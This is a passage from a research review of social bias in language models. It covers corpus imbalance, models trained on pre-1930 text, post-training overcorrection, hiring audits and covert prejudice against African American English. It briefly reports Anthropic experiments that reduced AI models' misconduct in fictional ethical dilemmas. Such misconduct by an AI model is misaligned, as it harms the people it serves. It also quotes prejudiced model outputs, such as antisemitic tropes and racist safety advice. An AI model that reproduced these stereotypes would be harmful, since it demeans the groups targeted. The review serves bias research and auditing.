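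Low temperature is probably not the main cause. One of the four settings used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and the other three favoured more likely words. The sampling setting and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. But this analysis could have missed some of temperature's effect, because a lower temperature should reduce women's share in mostly male jobs and raise it in mostly female ones, and these changes could partly cancel out.

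Part of the gap may come from how Thaler and colleagues measured it. In Dolma, they counted gendered words near occupation names. In the output, they discarded every text that mentioned both genders or neither, which can make a modest imbalance look larger. Suppose each text contains two gendered words, and each word is independently male 80% of the time. Then 64% of texts are entirely male and 4% entirely female, so 94% of the remaining texts are male. Gendered words in real texts aren't independent, since a story about one man will keep calling him "he", but the Dolma and output percentages still don't measure quite the same thing. The openings are also unlike most sentences in Dolma. A stricter test would compare the model's continuations with continuations of the same openings in Dolma.

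The study is good evidence that OLMo's output follows the imbalance in its corpus, especially alongside the pretraining experiments by Nadkarni and colleagues. Exactly how much OLMo amplifies that imbalance is less certain.

Other results are harder to trace to the text. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested 28 models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and OLMo, on pairs of sentences such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". Apart from the pronoun, the sentences had no words that lean strongly towards one gender. A model passed on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models passed on only 9–41% of pairs, and 22 of the 28 favoured "he" in the example above.

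Belem and colleagues expected a model that had learned the statistics of its corpus to show no preference on such sentences, but their way of selecting neutral words does not quite justify this. They measured how much more often a word occurs near "she" than chance would predict, and compared that with the same figure for "he". If the two figures are equal, the word leaves the odds of "he" versus "she" at the corpus's overall ratio. A model trained on text in which "he" is more common should therefore prefer "he", even in a sentence full of neutral words.

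That could explain a general preference for "he", but some models preferred "she". On short sentences that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, MPT 30B favoured the female version 58 percentage points more often than the male one, while Mixtral 8x7B favoured the male version by 52 points. On two older sets of sentences about occupations, every model favoured "he", even after the researchers had removed sentences with strongly gendered words, so filtering out such words would not be enough to make a model even-handed. Neither using larger models nor removing duplicate training text consistently helped. The researchers doubt that the training data offer a simple explanation. Combinations of individually neutral words may carry gender associations that a word-by-word filter misses, or the models may differ for reasons that have little to do with social prejudice.

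### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models from scratch on text written before a certain date. The training data contains little or no later writing, so researchers can use these models to study how much a model's prejudices depend on its training text.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Size of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | English, 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words |
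| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | 47–349 million | 3.1 billion words |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | Separate versions ending between 1913 and 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Talkie-1930 | English, up to 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

The Polish models provide one of the few measurements of prejudice. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) gave two of them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" in period spelling. Both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic report and invented the statistics. It gave a figure of 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, 82,000 Jews in the whole province. Given the prompt "We are informed from Warsaw that",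 the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group.

Two samples can't show how often a neutral opening leads to prejudice, so Kocur ran a larger test on the 349-million-parameter model. The model continued 2,577 passages from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group, and 320 of the continuations (12.4%) mentioned one. Kocur reports that a reading of 32 of these, chosen without regard to their content, found prejudice in three. This suggests a rate of about 1% across all neutral prompts, but with so few readings, the true rate could easily be about three times lower or higher. Automated judging did not settle the matter, because when five modern language models applied the same written criterion to an earlier selection, the highest resulting rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest.

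Talkie-1930 has given moral judgments typical of its period. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had it complete 12 sentences 25 times each, on subjects such as contraception, married women's paid work and same-sex relations. One completion called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage." Talkie-1930 took the opposite side from GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, on 10 of the 12 subjects.

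The researchers chose these subjects because they were morally contested, so ten out of twelve doesn't estimate how often the two models would disagree in general. GPT-5.5 also differs from Talkie-1930 in size and post-training, and it often declined to take a side until the researchers forced a choice. The contrast therefore doesn't isolate the effect of old text. Talkie-1930's developers have released a model with the same design and training budget but trained on modern web text, which would make a better comparison.

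Yakura and colleagues also compared Talkie-1930's answers with the oldest available polls on eight of the subjects, and the answers matched the majority view on five. Those polls began only in the mid-1930s, several years after the model's training text ends. Even a perfect match would not show what most people believed in 1930, since the model learned from people who could write, get published and have their work preserved.

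The evidence on TimeCapsule is mostly about its corpus and the associations it learned. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) counted about 218 million masculine pronouns in the corpus and 44 million feminine ones, a ratio of about five to one. Without other context, a model that matched this ratio would choose a masculine pronoun 83% of the time. They also plotted 50 words about civilisation and empire based on how the model associated them. "Progress" appeared near "dominion", "conquest" and "empire", whereas in a modern version of BERT it appeared near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". The first grouping fits the language of British imperialism. But the researchers chose the words themselves, and reducing many dimensions to two can distort distances, so the plot illustrates an association but doesn't measure how often the model expresses it.

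People can easily read too much into a single output from such a model. TimeCapsule responded to the word "computer" with a description of a diseased lung. Grigorian and Yaghoobian suggest that the model linked calculation to medical statistics, and medical statistics to disease. This is possible, but a weak model also often produces text with no such logic.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Language Model from 1913* that TypewriterLM may generate offensive content. Their tests mainly cover its general abilities and whether it has information about events after 1913. They found that it had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because libraries had catalogued some journals under the year of their first issue and later volumes had entered the corpus. If later values entered the same way, they will be harder to detect than a date. Ranke-4B could support a more controlled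 comparison, since the training text for each version ends in a different year. Researchers could ask each version the same questions and see when the answers change.

Together, these samples show that training on text from a period can give a model that period's prejudices, even if no one instructs it to express them. They are much weaker evidence of how common such output is. Researchers have yet to run a systematic swap test across models that differ only in the date of their training text.

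### Many voices in one corpus

The Polish samples also show how much depends on the opening. "The Jewish question" was a common phrase in writing that treated Jews as a problem, so a model that has learned its corpus well should continue it in that vein. A news item from Warsaw could come from many more kinds of article. In general, the probability of the next word is an average over the kinds of source that might have produced the text so far:

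P(next word | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(next word | source, context)

Suppose a corpus contains two newspapers, one hostile to immigrants and one sympathetic. The hostile paper supplies 70% of the sentences beginning "The immigrants are" and completes half of its own with an insult. The sympathetic paper never does. Given only this opening, the best prediction is a 35% chance of an insult. If the preceding paragraph makes it 95% likely that the text came from the sympathetic paper, the chance falls to 2.5%. If it makes the hostile paper 95% likely, the chance rises to 47.5%. The model can learn this without labels for the two papers, because its loss is lowest when its predictions match how often insults follow in each context.

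Kocur measured this effect on spelling, which is easier to count than prejudice. Polish writers of the period used both "-cya" and "-cja" for the same word ending, and each newspaper tended to stick to one. After neutral prompts, the 349-million-parameter model used "-cja" 27% of the time, close to the 33% in comparable text excluded from its training. When Kocur put four passages that used only "-cya" before the same prompts, the share of "-cja" fell to 3%. The parameters were the same in both tests. The model had learned the mix of spellings, and the context determined how often it used each.

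The moral views a model expresses can also vary with the context. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, people who talked to Talkie-1930 pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but contradicted this in its judgments about particular groups. Old books and newspapers contain both kinds of statement, often from the same writers. They also contain the arguments of abolitionists and suffragists, and a prompt written in the style of an abolitionist pamphlet should make those arguments more likely. Modern corpora are similarly mixed, with racist forums as well as histories of racism and guides to avoiding it. A model that reproduces its corpus therefore won't necessarily express the corpus's most common prejudice in every context.

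Context can only draw on what is in the corpus, however, and a model has little to learn from voices that are rare there. C4 contains very little African American English, so a model trained on it would have few examples of how speakers of the dialect write about themselves. A model with a 1930 cutoff can continue a suffragist's speech, but if the cutoff holds, its training text includes nothing from the civil rights movement of the 1950s and 1960s.

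## What post-training removes, leaves and overcorrects

A prompt selects among patterns that a model has already learned. Post-training can change the patterns themselves, because it changes the model's parameters.

### How training can move a model away from its corpus

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers. The penalty works as in pretraining, but developers choose the text, so they can include answers that make no assumption about a nurse's sex. Preference training compares two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

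Developers usually limit how far the last two methods can move a model, so that it doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well. With the standard form of this limit, the ideal result of training is:

P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × e^(score/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the strength of the limit. Suppose a model writes "she" for 20% of engineers and 90% of nurses, and the scores slightly favour stories about women, by enough to multiply the odds of "she" by four. The model then writes "she" for 50% of engineers and 97% of nurses. The average has risen, but the odds of "she" are still 36 times higher for a nurse than for an engineer. Nothing in the formula makes training stop at an even split, so if the scores multiplied the odds by 16 instead, the model would write "she" for 80% of engineers.

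A model therefore doesn't have to repeat the prejudices of its data. Matching the corpus gives the lowest loss in pretraining, but post-training has a different target. The formula also suggests that if the scores don't distinguish between two answers, their relative odds stay the same, so a stereotype that nobody thought to penalise can survive post-training. To narrow the gap in pronouns between nurses and engineers, the scores would have to favour "he" for nurses and "she" for engineers.

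### One model at four stages

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) measured how each stage of post-training changed one model, OLMo 3 7B, whose developer has published its training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The base model and three later copies wrote 19,200 short stories about people in 15 occupations. For half of the stories, the prompt stated the person's gender. For the rest, the model had to choose a gender, and a second language model labelled the choice. The researchers tested this labelling method on the stories with a stated gender, and it was right 90.5% of the time.

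| Stage | What the model learns from | Odds of a female character, compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.1 million example exchanges | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks whose answers a program can check | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a 50% share of women to 76%, but a 5% share to only 14%. The evidence that women became more common after fine-tuning is strong, but it is weaker for the later stages because the intervals overlap heavily and the analysis compares each stage only with the base model.

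Occupation mattered far more than the stage of training. Across all four copies, the odds of a female character were more than a thousand times higher for nurses than for carpenters. Women were overrepresented relative to the American workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and this gap grew with each stage. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that post-training added women across occupations while the base model's stereotypes persisted, much as in the example with the general preference for "she". Their regression cannot test this conclusion because it assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same factor in every occupation. Better evidence comes from the separate results for each occupation, in which the male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have a female character.

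It is unclear where the extra women came from. The fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of its mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Copying these ratios would not have doubled the odds. But the occupation check covered only the users' messages, and fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to write the replies, which could have a different balance. The researchers did not audit the preference pairs. They also had to word the prompts differently for the base model, because it cannot reliably follow instructions, and this may explain some of the jump at the first stage.

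Pretraining may have contributed too. The OLMo 3 base model already overrepresented women, relative to their real share, in nearly all of 84 occupations. By contrast, the older OLMo 7B base model, which Thaler and colleagues studied, wrote about women less often than its training corpus did.

When the prompt stated the person's gender, post-training made stories about men more varied in content than stories about women. In the base model, the stories about women were slightly more varied. Fine-tuning increased variety by 0.99 standard deviations for stories about men but only 0.27 for stories about women, which left the men's stories more varied by about half a standard deviation. Detecting this difference requires comparing many stories about people who differ only in gender.

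### Near-perfect scores and stereotyped stories

Developers often test for social bias with BBQ (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a set of multiple-choice questions. In one item, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab with Uber, and the model must say which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. A second version describes one of them as struggling, and that person is then the correct answer, even if it is the grandson.

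Recent models do very well on BBQ. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, and describes GPT-5.4 as having reached the test's ceiling too. This is a real improvement, because it means these models rarely guess from a stereotype when they can choose "not enough information". But a model that always chose that option would get every question right when the text doesn't give the answer and every question wrong when it does, so a single percentage means little unless it covers both kinds of question. BBQ has also been public for years, and models may have learned some of its questions in training.

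A writer who invents a character has to give her at least some attributes, such as a job, a family or an income. Le Jeune and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety company Giskard, asked 23 models for about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as being Jewish or having a high income, and placed the character in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from each story.

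The researchers looked for attributes that were at least twice as common among characters with the fixed trait as among characters in general. If 4% of all characters worked in finance but 10% of Jewish characters did, for example, the attribute would be 2.5 times as common among Jewish characters. They found 1,580 statistically significant associations that met this threshold. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted it as harmful if the median answer was at least 4 on a five-point scale.

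Every model produced harmful associations along with about 200 harmless ones. The number of harmful associations ranged from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve models associated Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 associated non-binary characters with the arts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that users rated more highly tended to produce a slightly larger number of harmful associations.

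These counts depend on the threshold. If women are 60% of a model's characters, even a job held only by women has a ratio of 1.67, so the method would miss it. A model that writes about women very often could seem to have fewer gender stereotypes than it does. But an association can have a ratio of two even if it appears in only a small minority of stories. Because almost 90% of the raters were white and all lived in one country, they may also have missed stereotypes that are familiar elsewhere.

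The associations changed with the language. About half of the harmful ones appeared in no more than two of the ten languages a model was tested in. In English, models portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated. They linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries, so a developer who tests a model only in English would not find that link. Some stereotypes appeared in all ten languages, including the portrayal of administrative workers as women.

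The results for BBQ and for stories are compatible, because a model can decline to guess who struggled with a phone and still make most of the secretaries in its stories women. Le Jeune and colleagues did not test the base models, so the stories cannot show how much bias post-training had already removed.

### "Alone with an Algerian"

Prejudice can also appear openly in a single answer. In August 2026, people noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the automatic summaries above its search results, gave safety warnings to users who typed that they were alone with someone from certain groups. When Tangermann and Christian (2026) searched for "I'm alone with an African", the summary told them to lock the door and call emergency services if they felt unsafe (*Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups of People*).

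A few days later, a French comedian posted a video of a swap test, described in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes* (Saliou, 2026). When she typed that she was alone with an Italian, the summary recommended enjoying the Italian charm while listening to her intuition. For an Algerian, its second sentence gave the number for the police. The accusations spread through the French media, as *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Euronews, 2026) reported. Google then corrected the search feature, according to *Google corrige busca com IA* (Fraga, 2026).

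People had tried most of these searches only once or twice, and the answers varied. Mitra (2026), a search engine researcher, reports in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* getting a hostile answer about Muslims but not about Christians or Hindus, although other users reported warnings about other religions. Mitra suggests that the results differed by place, time and user, and that Google may also pick among possible answers at random. The summaries also draw on web pages, so some of the prejudice may have come from the search results rather than the model's training.

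That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Saliou repeated the test on the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and found that all three favoured Western nationalities over several African ones, to varying degrees, and presented "gitans", a French word for some Romani people, as dangerous. None of these prompts was a question about whether Algerians or Romani people are dangerous. Developers can easily foresee that question and train a model to answer it well, but it is harder to foresee that someone will type half a sentence about who is in the room.

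### Some prejudices get more attention than others

The 23 models in StereoTales also rated how harmful the associations were, and their ratings correlated moderately with people's (0.62). Models rated stereotypes involving gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and those involving income, education, religion or immigration status as less harmful. The differences were at most about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Le Jeune and colleagues note that fairness research has long concentrated on gender. Education and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations, so a developer who used a model to score answers in post-training might miss the stereotypes that most needed correction.

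Claire, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *Stereotypically Yours*, a study of chatbots that play companions of a given race. They told three models to answer as people of different races, genders, incomes and ages, and gave each character two psychological questionnaires. One measures aggression on a scale from 29 to 145, and the other measures submissiveness from 16 to 80. The figures below compare otherwise identical characters, and those for race compare only men.

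| Difference in aggression score | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white | No reliable difference | +21.3 | +7.7 |
| Indigenous compared with white | No reliable difference | +32.5 | +10.3 |
| Asian compared with white | −10.3 | +9.2 | No reliable difference |
| Lower compared with middle income | +13.3 | +13.0 | +7.8 |

GPT-5-nano did not portray Black, Hispanic or Indigenous men as more aggressive than white men, but it still portrayed poorer characters as more aggressive. All three models portrayed women as less aggressive and more submissive than men, and Asian men as more submissive than white men. Claire and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have specifically targeted racial stereotypes, which would explain why gender and income gaps remained. This is plausible, but they compared three different models rather than one model before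 and after post-training, so GPT-5-nano might never have had the larger racial gaps.

The size of the gap between white and Black characters can also mislead. Ministral-14B differed from the other two models mainly because its white characters were unusually peaceful, with an average predicted score of 76 against 94 and 97. Its Black characters scored about the same as theirs. These results also come from a questionnaire answered in character, and the stereotype might be weaker, stronger or different in a long conversation with a companion.

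### Overcorrection

A model overcorrects when an attempt to remove one bias produces the opposite bias. The extra women in OLMo 3's stories might be an example, although Gadhia and colleagues use employment figures only as a reference point and don't argue that stories should match them.

Fulgu and Capraro looked for overcorrection in 2024, in seven experiments that Maier (2026) summarises in *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down*. They gave sentences that a child might write to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Some sentences were stereotypically feminine, such as one about a favourite doll, and others were stereotypically masculine, such as one about a Superman figure. The researchers scored each answer 0 if the gender matched the stereotype, 0.5 if it was non-binary, and 1 if it was the opposite gender.

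| Average distance from the stereotype | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine sentences | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Masculine sentences | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The models readily associated a girl with a Superman figure but almost never a boy with a doll, so half of the stereotype remained. A model with no gender stereotypes would score about 0.5 on both kinds of sentence, if it chose boys and girls equally often. By that standard, GPT-3.5 was close to balanced on the masculine sentences and heavily stereotyped on the feminine ones. The later models moved back towards the stereotype on both.

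GPT-3.5 also attributed "I drew a boy with blonde curls" to a girl nine times out of ten, and five of the nine explanations mentioned diversity. This isn't clearly a mistake, since girls also draw boys. The explanations are also weak evidence of why the model chose a girl, because a model's account of its own answer isn't a reliable guide to what caused it.

The results on violence are harder to defend. Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable various acts would be to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Abusing a woman got the lowest possible rating every time, while abusing a man averaged 4.2. For torture, the ratings were 4.3 for a woman and 4.7 for a man. GPT-4 thus rated torturing a woman as more acceptable than abusing her, even though it ranked torture as the worse act when nobody's gender was mentioned. Post-training may have taught the model to reject phrases about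 abusing or harassing women without teaching it a consistent principle about harming people. The experiments didn't include a version of GPT-4 from before post-training, so they cannot confirm this.

### Why hiring audits disagree

Overcorrection might also explain some of the conflicting results on hiring. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put names associated with different groups on the same résumés. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%. But Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models rating applicants for teaching jobs slightly favoured women and people who were not white. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found an advantage for women in several industries,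 as Gadhia and colleagues note. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found higher scores for women but lower ones for Black men.

The audits tested different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan used programs that turn a résumé and a job advertisement into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. These programs are trained to find related texts, not to judge candidates or give answers that people approve of. The other audits used chat models, which had been through the kind of post-training that can penalise openly unequal treatment. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the advantage they found for women and minorities. Giving the same résumés to all four copies of OLMo 3 would be a good test of this.

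The measures also differ. A group can win 85% of tests by a large margin or a tiny one. Even a tiny margin can matter, depending on how selective the employer is. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, and one group averages half a point more. If the employer interviews the top half of candidates, 52% of that group get an interview instead of 50%. If the employer interviews only the top 2%, the gap shrinks to about 0.3 percentage points, but members of the favoured group are about 13% more likely to get an interview.

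No single audit can establish that AI in general favours one group in hiring. Averages can hide opposite effects. In the audit by An, Huang and colleagues, comparing women with men would miss the penalty for Black men in particular, and comparing Black with white candidates would mix Black women's results with Black men's. The choice of job also matters. Most American schoolteachers are women, so a model that associates teaching with women might favour them for that reason alone. The wording of the task can change the result as well, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added realistic details about the employer.

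### Does the training carry over?

Developers cannot write a training example for every job, language and half-finished search query, so the effect of post-training depends largely on whether models apply what they learn in one situation to others. Two Anthropic reports from 2026 give different impressions of how well they do this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero, although the training was quite unlike the test. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases that resembled the test, its score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not.

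Later in the year, Jack Lindsey was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. His view is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, because he was making a general judgment about many efforts, while they describe particular experiments in which some methods worked much better than others.

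Neither report measured racism or sexism, but the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest what might go wrong. Training a model on questions like those in BBQ could raise its score without changing which characters it makes secretaries. Teaching it why stereotypes harm people might generalize better, and researchers could test this by giving it the StereoTales prompts before and after training. They would also need to check for overcorrection, because a model that had only learned to write about more women could score better on some of these tests.

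## Prejudice that remains when open statements are benign

Post-training can easily miss cues such as dialect. A developer may train a model on thousands of respectful answers to questions about Black people without including a single message in African American English. Over 30 million people speak this dialect, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026). It has its own grammatical rules, so "she be working" means that she works regularly, while "she working" means that she is working now. A model that judges people by such grammar can treat many Black users worse even when nobody mentions race, and even if it condemns racism when asked about it.

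### One message in two dialects

Researchers developed the "matched-guise" test around 1960 to study how people judge speech. It is a swap test in which the cue is dialect. Listeners hear the same message in two languages or accents and rate the speaker's character each time, so any difference in the ratings must come from the way of speaking.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the test to language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability that a model gave to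 various adjectives as the next word. An adjective's score is the average of this quantity over all the pairs:

log [P(adjective | African American English version) / P(adjective | standard version)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after one version and 0.1% after the other, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. A score of zero means that dialect makes no difference on average. Hofmann and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test with unrelated tweets in the two dialects. That test is less controlled but more realistic, because people who speak different dialects often write about different subjects.

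### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4 from 2023. They also asked the models directly about African Americans. The table shows the most strongly associated adjectives for three OpenAI models, including the older GPT-3, which the researchers added to study the effect of post-training.

| Model | When the prompt named African Americans | When the prompt quoted African American English |
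|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Hofmann and colleagues compared these adjectives with the ones Americans chose to describe African Americans in studies from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. The models' associations with the dialect agreed most with the 1933 stereotypes, and their agreement with the 2012 stereotypes was barely above chance. On average, the models' associations were even less favourable than the 1933 stereotypes.

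The paper therefore calls the models' covert stereotypes more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans that experiments have recorded. But the two sets of adjectives aren't directly comparable, because people in the historical studies described a named group, while the models described the author of a tweet. Some of the positive words from those studies, such as "musical" and "religious", would rarely suit a stranger's tweet about a bad dream. To find out whether models are more prejudiced than people, researchers would need people to rate the same tweets. People do show the same kind of bias. In a 2022 experiment by King and colleagues, which Hofmann and colleagues describe, listeners found a speaker more criminal and less trustworthy when he gave his alibi in African American English.

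The difference between the two dialects within each model is much stronger evidence, and it extended to jobs. Of 84 occupations, the models associated professor, psychologist and economist among the most strongly with standard English. The occupations they associated most with African American English included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. An occupation's association with African American English explained about 19% of the variation in occupational prestige. The average score across all occupations was −0.046, so the models were also slightly less likely, on average, to name a job for a speaker of African American English.

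Hofmann and colleagues then invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models chose "convicted" over "acquitted" 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The difference in convictions appeared in every model that could be tested this way. The difference in death sentences appeared in all of them except T5, because of one of its smaller versions.

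A tweet about a dream is no evidence of guilt, so the models had only weak associations on which to base a verdict. In a case with fingerprints and witnesses, dialect might matter far less, or only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The experiment shows that dialect can influence a verdict, but not how large the influence would be in a real court. Hofmann and colleagues oppose using language models in court at all.

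### What human feedback changed

GPT-3.5 was trained on human preferences, unlike GPT-3. Hofmann and colleagues rated how favourable each model's top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2. For prompts that named African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For prompts in African American English, it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger models predicted African American English better than smaller ones and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice.

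Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. A simpler explanation is that the people who compared answers saw many that mentioned race and few in which dialect made a difference. The associations with dialect could then have survived without concealment. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is also an imperfect test of human feedback, because the models differed in other ways. Hofmann and colleagues write at one point that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but they found no reliable increase in their own test. The gap between overt and covert prejudice grew because the overt answers improved.

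A similar split appears when models write in the dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models' text contained stereotypes about how African Americans grow up, but had a more positive tone than text by people. The models also used too few of the dialect's grammatical features. A filter that looks for hostile language would probably miss these stereotypes because the tone is positive.

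### Race, prestige or unfamiliar grammar?

A matched-guise test shows that dialect changed a judgment, but African American English may suggest that the writer is young, poor or writing informally, as well as Black. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain their results, and concluded that neither was enough. They also tested eight features of the dialect separately, including "finna" (about to) and "ain't", and each produced the stereotypes to some degree.

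Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji tried to find out whether language models react more to a writer's apparent race or to the prestige of the writer's dialect. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Each group expressed the same meaning in standard American English, African American English, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. If models mainly react to race, they should be biased against all three varieties that suggest a Black writer, including standard Nigerian English. If they mainly react to prestige, they should treat standard Nigerian English much better than Pidgin.

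The researchers asked ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate. They measured the probabilities of words such as "trustworthy" and "shady", producing over half a million scores. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that the researchers chose housing partly because earlier research had documented discrimination there. In telephone experiments in the United States, landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about their income.

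A dialect's low prestige can be enough to bias language models against its speakers, even without a racial difference. German dialects such as Bavarian have long been seen as the speech of peasants, and *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that every model it tested associated their speakers with negative adjectives. The models, which included GPT-5 and Llama according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025), also discriminated against dialect speakers in decisions. Race may still have a separate effect on judgments of African American English.

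The German study also found that a prompt stating that someone speaks a dialect increased the bias more than a prompt written in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found the reverse for African Americans. One plausible reason is that developers have put a lot of work into how models respond to the words "African American" and almost none into how they respond to "speaks Bavarian". If so, overt prejudice is weaker than covert prejudice only for groups that developers have paid attention to.

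Some apparent prejudice may be unfamiliarity. Wu and colleagues tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they tended to continue in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English. The dialect is rare in corpora like C4, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because a model that predicts well should pick up the dialect from the context, as Wieszcz-XIX did with spelling. Post-training that rewards standard English could also be responsible. In either case, the model works less well for people who write in the dialect, without necessarily associating them with laziness or crime. "Correcting" their dialect is a representational harm, but it needs a different remedy than rating them as less honest does.

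The person or program that writes the two versions can distort the result too. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) used real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Two OpenAI models rewrote each complaint in 36 ways to suggest writers of different ages, locations, education levels and incomes, and were told to preserve every fact. If a rewriting model exaggerates how poor rural people write, the test measures reactions to a caricature. Each model also judged only its own rewrites, so a difference between the two models could come from the writing or the judging. The researchers did fix their analysis before creating the last 72,000 versions and ran it on them only once, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

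### Word pairs and longer reasoning

Other tests of covert bias use no dialect at all. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the original test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can, and psychologists compare their speed when a pairing fits a stereotype with their speed when it doesn't. Bai and colleagues instead give a model two names, such as Ben and Julia, and a list of words about careers and home life. The model has to write one of the names next to each word. The score for this example is:

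(share of Ben's words that are about careers) + (share of Julia's words that are about home) − 1

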